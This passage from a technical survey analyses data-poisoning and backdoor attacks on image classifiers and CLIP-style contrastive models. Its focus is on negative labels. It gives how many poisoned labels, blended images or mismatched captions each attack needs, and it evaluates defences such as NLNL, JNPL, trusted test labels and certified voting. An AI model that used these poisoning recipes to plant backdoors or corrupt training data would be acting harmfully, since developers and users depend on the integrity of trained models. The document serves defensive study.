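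The network soon recognises the dog at one end of the series. Because it gives similar answers to similar images, its confidence in "dog" rises for the next blend until the method treats that guess as a label. The same thing then happens with the blend after that, and so the wrong answer spreads along the series. In one run, the network's answer for the cat end changed to the target class after about 80 passes through the data. With methods that use a threshold, this attack depends on high confidence, since the "dog" label can spread from a blend to the next only after the network has become sure of it.

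Adding blended images equal to 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 images for CIFAR-10, made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer in 67% of trials across three datasets and three methods. At 0.5%, the rate was 91%. Each setting had only eight trials, because each trial required training a network from scratch. In a larger test of 1,600 shortened training runs, the attack succeeded 51% of the time. More accurate methods were easier to attack, apparently because they make better use of the unlabelled images. When the attacker knew none of the labelled images, about half of the attempts succeeded with blended images equal to 1% of the unlabelled data.

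A backdoor needs a different approach because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, added a faint repeating grid to images of the target class and put them among the unlabelled data. The network first predicts the right class from the picture. As it trains on that prediction, it learns to rely on the grid, which is simpler than the pictured object. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the network assigned more than 80% of test images with the grid to the target class in most of the combinations of dataset and method they tried. The attacker didn't need to know the labelled images or the network's design.

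Neither attack targeted pseudo-negative labels, but the same planted images could plausibly corrupt them. Once the network guesses "dog" for the cat photograph, the program stops producing "not a dog" for it and sometimes produces "not a cat". No annotator or attacker has to write a false label. Whether the wrong guess would spread through the blends as easily is less clear, because without a confidence threshold, the blends in the middle of the series would get negative labels from the start, when the guesses are still nearly random.

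### Captions that don't match

Contrastive training, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes the others apart, also uses negatives, but without anyone labeling them. For each image, the captions of all other images in the batch count as non-matches, so in a batch of 1,024 pairs, each image has one match and 1,023 implicit negatives.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked networks trained the same way as CLIP. They paired a chosen photograph with several captions that described something else, such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". With just three such pairs among 3 million, the network had a 40% chance of assigning the photograph to the attackers' chosen class out of 1,000. The captions had to vary because, with only one, the network could reduce its loss by changing its representation of the caption instead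 of its representation of the photograph.

The harm came from false matches. A false negative here is a pair that belongs together but that training pushes apart, such as a cat photograph and the caption of another cat photograph in the same batch, when that caption would fit either one. The attack may also produce some false negatives, because training moves a cat photograph with a basketball caption away from any genuine cat captions in its batch. But like a wrong negative label, a false negative moves the photograph away from the right answer without moving it toward a particular wrong one, so false negatives alone can't lead it to "basketball".

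Three pairs were enough because they contained the photograph that the attacker wanted the network to misclassify, so the network only had to memorise it. A backdoor that worked on other photographs needed about 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, for a 50% success rate. Carlini and Terzis made these pairs by adding a small square patch to many different images and giving them captions for the target class.

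### What each attack costs

The table compares the attacks. The rows for negative labels are calculations for an idealised learner on CIFAR-10, and the other rows are experimental results.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How much | What goes wrong | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong negative labels | Chosen labels | 278 of 50,000 | The classifier starts to call all cats dogs | "Not a cat" on some cats |
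| Selected negative labels | Chosen labels | About 556 of 50,000 | "Cat" and "dog" tie for all cats | No false labels, but "not a dog" is missing from cats |
| Optimised label flips (Xiao and colleagues) | Positive labels | Less than 10% of 200, on half the data sets | A two-class classifier is reduced to guessing | Wrong labels and poor accuracy |
| Flips aimed at one image (Ilyas and colleagues) | Positive labels | 35 of 50,000 | One test image gets a wrong answer, for half of the images | 35 wrong labels |
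| Label-only backdoor (*Label Poisoning is All You Need*) | Positive labels | 1,000 of 50,000 | 99.4% of trucks with the trigger get the target class | Wrong labels and slightly lower accuracy |
| Altered images (Fowl and colleagues) | Pixels | All 50,000 images | Accuracy falls from 94.6% to 6.3% | Correct labels and faint changes, but very poor accuracy |
| Blended images (*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*) | Unlabelled images | 0.1% of them | One chosen image gets the target class in 67% of trials | Odd-looking blends |
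| Unlabelled backdoor (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Unlabelled images | 0.2% of the data | Over 80% of marked images get the target class, in most tests | A faint grid on some images |
| False captions (Carlini and Terzis) | Image–caption pairs | 3 of 3 million | One chosen image gets the target class in 40% of trials | Captions that don't fit |

The attacks can't be ranked by their success rates because they have different goals. Thirty-five flipped labels change the answer for one photograph, while 278 rewritten negative labels would, in theory, change it for every cat. Changing it for every cat by flipping positive labels would take about 2,501 changes. An attacker who wants one picture misclassified would therefore choose a different attack from one who wants a whole class misclassified. The success rates also count a wrong answer the same whether the network gave it a probability of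 51% or 99%.

Wrong negative labels are also easier to pass off as accidents. If a reviewer checks 100 random labels, the chance of finding at least one of the attacker's is about 7% for 35 changed labels, 43% for 278 and 87% for 1,000. But at the error rate in *CLImage*, 100 negative labels would contain about four accidental errors, and a reviewer who found a cat labeled "not a cat" couldn't tell from the label alone whether it was an accident or an attack.

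## What protects a classifier that learns from negative labels?

No single measure protects a classifier that learns from negative labels. Two measures look useful against an attacker who targets one class. One is to choose at random which class to ask each annotator about, and the other is to test the finished classifier on a few images with trusted positive labels. A learner that draws its negative labels at random from unreliable positive labels can tolerate many random errors, so negative labels are sometimes presented as a defence. They don't provide that protection when the attacker supplies them. The experiments in this section simulate accidental errors or alter the images, and the conclusions about attackers come from arithmetic.

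### Drawing negative labels from doubtful positive ones

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the wrong positive label "car". Ordinary training would push the network towards "car". *NLNL* (Kim, Yim and colleagues, 2019) instead picks a random class other than "car", such as "bird", and uses the complementary loss to train the network on "not a bird", which is true. The negative label misleads the network only if the random class is "dog", which happens one time in nine when there are ten classes. The program picks a new random class each time it uses the image.

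Training has three stages of 720 epochs each:

1. The network trains on every image, using the drawn negative labels.
2. It continues with only those images whose given label has a probability above 1/K.
3. It switches to the ordinary loss and the given labels, but only for images whose given label has a probability above 50%.

The method treats images that don't qualify for the third stage as mislabelled and discards their labels. It then trains a new network on the remaining images and uses that network to replace the discarded labels.

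Kim and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 after randomly replacing some labels. In the table, recall is the share of mislabelled images that the filter caught, and precision is the share of flagged images that were mislabelled.

| Wrong positive labels | Images flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10.3% | 92.9% | 85.2% |
| 27% | 27.6% | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| 45% | 45.2% | 95.8% | 95.4% |

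The numbers in the first row are slightly inconsistent, since the recall and the number of flagged images imply a precision of about 82%. In the second row, 270 of every 1,000 images have wrong labels. The filter misses about ten of them and discards about 17 correct labels.

Kim and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the probability that the network gives an image's assigned label, rather than the class it predicts. The filter works because this probability is low for mislabelled images at the end of the first stage, whereas ordinary training raises it for correct and wrong labels alike. If the network gives the dog mislabelled "car" a 98% probability of being a dog, its confidence in "car" is low, but its confidence in the usual sense is very high. The finding therefore doesn't show that negative labels make networks less confident in their predictions.

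### What the random draw changes

On a ten-class problem, if 27% of the positive labels are wrong, only 3% of the negative labels drawn from them are wrong. But the limit at which random errors change an idealised learner's answer falls by the same factor, from 90% with positive labels to 10% with negative ones, so both error rates are 30% of their limits. NLNL failed to converge when 80% of the positive labels were wrong, which makes 8.9% of the negative labels wrong, just below the limit.

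Drawing negative labels at random doesn't help against a targeted attack either. As with negative labels drawn from a network's guesses, the classifier's answer changes once more than half of the cats have the wrong positive label "dog". On CIFAR-10 that takes 2,501 flips, which produce about 278 wrong negative labels in each pass through the data. The random draw therefore forces an attacker who edits positive labels to make about nine times as many changes as one who could write those 278 negative labels directly.

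NLNL helps reduce memorisation of wrong labels. In the experiment with 27% wrong labels, test accuracy under ordinary training rose early and then fell as the network fitted the errors, but it kept improving with drawn negative labels. The wrong label can still be inferred from the draws, though, because over 720 epochs an image wrongly labelled "car" receives every negative label except "not a car".

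Some of the resistance may come from slow learning. At the start of training, each negative label raises the logit of the given class by only 1/90 with ten classes and 1/9,900 with 100, so Kim and colleagues had to use 110 negative labels per image to train on CIFAR-100 in the same number of epochs. The first stage alone also leaves the network unsure about many correct labels. When 45% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 89% of the images. But slow learning can't explain all of it, because the full filter beat one based on ordinary training that was stopped before the network memorised the errors.

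Errors that always replace a class with the same wrong class are closer to an attack than random errors are. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 when 40% of the positive labels are wrong. Each wrong label is either a random class or always the next class in a group of similar classes.

| Method | Random wrong class | Always the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| NLNL | 66.4% | 45.7% |
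| Forward correction with the true matrix | 54.7% | 70.8% |

NLNL outperformed ordinary training by 18 points when the errors were random but by only three when they were directed. Forward correction did well on the directed errors because its transition matrix described them.

Kim and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in each of five CIFAR-10 classes to a single similar class. An idealised learner would get all five classes wrong and score 50%. Ordinary training reached 57.6% and NLNL 74.4%, and it isn't clear why both did better than 50%. Real networks may sometimes recover when most labels are wrong, but an attacker who rewrites negative labels doesn't need to make most of them wrong.

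### Reducing the damage from a bad draw

Two years later, *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when the drawn label rules out the true class. If the network gives a cat photograph 98% for cat, the label "not a cat" lowers the cat logit by 0.98 in a step of size 1. The paper's method, JNPL, multiplies the complementary loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the ruled-out class, and treats this factor as a constant when calculating the step. The same label then lowers the cat logit by only 0.02. The label "not a truck" has almost the same effect as before, because the probability of "truck" is low.

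This helps only while the network is right. If a tampered network is confident that a cat is a dog, the method also discounts the correct label "not a dog". In the earlier example with dog at 78% and cat at 12.5%, one such label lowered dog to 54%, but with the extra factor it lowers dog only to 74%. If an attacker made the network confident in the wrong answer early, later correct labels would therefore do less to correct it.

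JNPL trains on positive labels at the same time as negative ones. It uses an image for positive training only if every class except one has a probability below 1/K. The remaining class can be the given label or the network's own prediction. The ordinary loss raises that class's logit by 0.5 when its probability is 50% and by only 0.02 when it is 98%. JNPL's version raises it by about 1.0 and 0.28 respectively, before a constant weighting of 0.01. This version is designed to keep strengthening answers that are already confident, which would include wrong ones.

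JNPL reached 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% directed errors, about 14 points more than NLNL. It needs only one training stage before relabelling. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were within a point of each other at most error rates. JNPL also did slightly better than eight other methods on Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping sites with about 38% wrong labels. Its accuracy there was 74.2%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training.

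*Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning for Enhanced Noisy Label Learning* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps two candidates for each image, the given label and the network's current prediction, and rules out all other classes instead of drawing negative labels at random. If a cat image is mislabeled "dog" but the network still predicts "cat", neither class receives a negative label. Once the network also predicts "dog", the method rules out the other nine classes, including "cat".

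On CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors, adding these negative labels to ordinary training raised accuracy from 35.5% to 54.7%, and the complete method reached 65.3%. With directed errors, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 33.2% as the error rate rose from 40% to 50%, when each class has as many wrong labels as right ones. Accuracy was higher, at 36.9%, with 80% random errors.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* uses negative labels only for images that seem to belong to none of the classes. It identifies them by checking whether the network's predictions for two altered copies of the image differ. The negative label is the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it is unlikely to be wrong, but it also changes the network's predictions very little. If that class has a probability of 0.1%, a training step lowers its logit by 0.001.

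The same method can also accept a positive label when the image's nearest neighbours all have that label and the network's predictions for those neighbours match it well enough on average. This makes sense when mistakes are scattered. But if an attacker relabels every black cat as a dog, a black cat's neighbours will mostly be other black cats with the same wrong label, and the rule could help the attack by accepting that label.

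### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

The choice of loss function can also make a classifier less sensitive to errors in its negative labels. Ishiguro and colleagues derived conditions on the loss under which noise in negative labels doesn't affect learning. Losses that met these conditions significantly improved results on benchmark datasets with noisy negative labels.

A simple example shows how such a loss can work. Let the penalty be p, the probability of the ruled-out class, instead of −log(1 − p). Summed over all the classes, this penalty is always 1. If a share η of the labels on cats are wrong and the rest are uniform, the average penalty is

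(1 − η)/(K − 1) × (1 − p_cat) + η × p_cat

This loss is lowest when the probability of "cat" is 100%, as long as η is below 1/K. With ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, an idealised learner using this loss would be certain of "cat", while one using the complementary loss would give it a probability of 55%. JNPL's modified loss produces the same training steps as this penalty, so it has the same tolerance.

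The tolerance makes a targeted attack worse. The tolerant loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the class that the labels rule out least often, however small its lead. If an attacker changes 100 "not a dog" labels per 1,000 cats to "not a cat", the complementary loss is lowest with dog at 90%, and the tolerant loss with dog at 100%. With 56 changes, the minimum needed, the complementary loss is lowest with dog at about 50% and the tolerant loss still with dog at 100%, although training would then push the classifier towards "dog" so weakly that it might never get that far. An attacker who only supplies labels could also benefit from the tolerance. By the earlier calculation, controlling slightly more than a tenth of the labels gives dog an estimate of only 11%, but the tolerant loss is again lowest with dog at 100%.

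Labels given in good faith can cause the same problem if workers rule out some classes more often than others. Suppose workers prefer to rule out vehicles and write "not a dog" on only 3% of cat images, while 3.9% of cat images are labeled "not a cat" by mistake. The classifier then minimizes its penalty on cat images by predicting dog with 100% confidence. This may partly explain why some robust losses did much better on synthetic errors than on the human labels in *CLImage*.

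The corresponding loss for positive labels, mean absolute error, has also had problems in practice. Kim and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study on CIFAR-10. With 20% random label errors, mean absolute error reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the ordinary loss. When 40% of the labels in five classes named a similar class, it reached 45.5%, versus 80.1%.

### Limiting what annotators can write

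How a developer collects labels determines how much influence each dishonest worker has. By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker needs to label just over 10% of the cats if workers may rule out any class, and about 22% if workers choose from four random options.

Misleading the classifier takes an even larger share of dishonest answers when each question asks whether the image belongs to one randomly chosen class. A dishonest worker can write "not a cat" on a cat photograph only when the question is about cats, which happens one time in ten. Honest workers write "not a dog" whenever the question is about dogs, also one time in ten. If dishonest workers answer a share s of the questions, "not a cat" appears at a rate of s/10 and "not a dog" at (1 − s)/10. The classifier's answer changes only when s passes one half, as with positive labels.

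| Procedure | Share of the cats' labels an attacker needs | Accounts needed if each labels 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Worker chooses any class | just over 10% | 11 |
| Worker chooses from four random options | about 22% | 22 |
| Developer picks the class at random | just over 50% | 51 |

Random questions also make missing labels easier to notice. A worker who wants to avoid answering "not a dog" has to skip the question or answer "yes", and the developer can count how often this happens without knowing any true labels. However, workers can no longer pick an easy class to rule out, and yes/no answers probably contain more errors.

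The last column of the table assumes that the developer limits each account to 1% of the images and assigns them at random. Without random assignment, the limit is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, and a worker free to choose could label only images of cats, covering a tenth of that class. A limit also requires the developer to recruit more workers, and it doesn't stop one person from opening many accounts.

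Mai and colleagues give each group of similar images a fixed list of four options, which could provide another safeguard. If each group were exactly one class and the lists were drawn at random from 100 classes, two given groups would share no options about 85% of the time. If those groups were cats and dogs, workers could then never give both the same label. The learner would need to know the lists to benefit, and imperfect groups would weaken the protection.

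### Using a few trusted labels

With a small set of trusted positive labels, a developer can estimate the transition matrix and use forward correction. Five images per class can be enough for a rough estimate, because the matrix is built from the predictions of a network that has learned from the labels on many similar images.

An estimate made after an attack includes the tampering, so forward correction can still work unless the cat and dog rows have become identical. But the estimate can miss an attack on a smaller group. If a tenth of all cats are black, a sample of five trusted cats will include no black ones 59% of the time, and the estimated cat row then won't reflect the different labels on black cats.

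Checking the labels directly takes far more trusted images. At the rate of honest mistakes in *CLImage*, about 3.9% of cat images would be labeled "not a cat", and an attacker needs to raise that to about 7.3%. To detect this increase four times out of five, a developer would need about 300 randomly chosen images known to show cats, even if the rate of honest mistakes were known exactly. Doing this for ten classes would take about 3,000 trusted labels, which is enough to train a classifier on directly.

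Testing the classifier's predictions takes much less work than checking its labels, because a small change in the labels can cause a large change in the predictions. Suppose a network normally recognises 80% of cats. The chance that it would misclassify at least eight of ten trusted cat images is less than one in 10,000, so a network that does is almost certainly faulty. Ten trusted images per class could therefore reveal an attack that makes the network classify nearly all cats as dogs. They probably wouldn't reveal an attack aimed only at black cats, and they would reveal a backdoor only if the test images contained the trigger.

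The test labels have to come from a source the attacker can't reach. Ishida and colleagues point out that their estimator lets developers choose between models by cross-validation using only negative labels. In cross-validation, the developer splits the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. Wang and colleagues found that choosing models with negative labels alone lowers accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the labels, and tampered labels can make the worse classifier look better. Splitting the data differently doesn't help, since every random part contains about the same proportion of tampered labels.

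### Guarantees against changed labels

The defences described so far may fail against an attack their designers didn't foresee. A certified defence comes with a proof that changing up to a certain number of training labels cannot change a particular prediction. One way to obtain such a proof is to divide the training set into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and predict the class with the most votes. The division must not depend on the labels, so that changing a label affects only one part and at most one vote. If "cat" leads every other class by more than 2r votes, then changing r labels can't change the prediction.

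This proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also applies to negative labels. But it is hard to train useful classifiers on the parts. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves 200 images in each, including about 20 cats, of which about two are labeled "not a dog". By the earlier measure, 200 negative labels contain about as much information as nine positive ones. Classifiers trained on so little information would often disagree, so the winning class would have a small lead and the guarantee would cover few changes.

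To guarantee a prediction against the 278 changes that could turn all cats into dogs, the developer would need at least 557 parts and a unanimous vote. Each part would have about 90 images, which together would carry as much information as four positive labels. Negative labels weaken this kind of defence in two ways, because the attacker needs fewer changes and each classifier learns less from its part.

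Guarantees for two-class problems carry over more easily to negative labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who tries to make a two-class linear classifier give one unseen example a chosen label, and who can change only the training labels. The attacker knows the type of classifier but not its loss, training procedure or weights. With two classes, "not a cat" means "dog", so a guarantee in this setting would also hold for negative labels. This equivalence doesn't hold with ten classes, because a wrong negative label no longer identifies the class the attacker wants.

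### Training against altered images

Adversarial training protects against a different threat, an attacker who alters images after training. Before each training step, the program slightly changes an image's pixels to increase the loss, then trains the network on the altered image. With positive labels, this change makes the network less likely to answer "cat" for a photograph of a cat.

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* found that combining this with the usual losses for negative labels fails on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, seven such losses produced accuracies between 11% and 15% on unaltered images, and on photographs of house numbers they all gave 19.6%. The experiments identified two causes:

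- The altered images are poor. Increasing the complementary loss for "not a truck" makes the cat look more like a truck, even if "dog" would be a much easier mistake to induce. The alteration doesn't specifically reduce the probability of "cat".
- The training steps conflict. Different images push the weights in very different directions, and early in training almost none of the signal reaches the network's first layer.

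The remedy also has two parts. The first gradually increases the permitted change to each pixel, from zero to the full amount, so that the network can learn something before the task becomes hard. The second gradually replaces the negative label with the network's own guess, using the loss

−(K − 1) × log(γ × (1 − p_ruled-out) + (1 − γ) × p_guess)

The guess is the class with the highest running average of past predictions, excluding the ruled-out class. As γ falls from 1 to 0 during training, the loss changes from the complementary loss multiplied by K − 1 to one that uses the guess as a positive label.

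The table shows results on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, the strongest test in the comparison, combines several ways of altering an image. The two-stage baseline first trains an ordinary network on the negative labels, uses it to label the training images, and then runs standard adversarial training on those labels.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Images altered by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| True positive labels | 78.1% | 43.5% |
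| Best direct combination | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Two-stage baseline | 65.0% | 38.9% |
| Gradual method | 65.9% | 40.3% |

Most of the improvement over the direct combination comes from having a usable guess of the true class, since the simple two-stage baseline gets within two points of the gradual method on both measures. All the negative labels in these tests were correct and uniform. If someone had tampered with them so that the network guessed "dog" for cats, both methods would then train the network on those cats with "dog" as a positive label. The network would learn to keep answering "dog" even when small changes to the image might otherwise have led it back to "cat".
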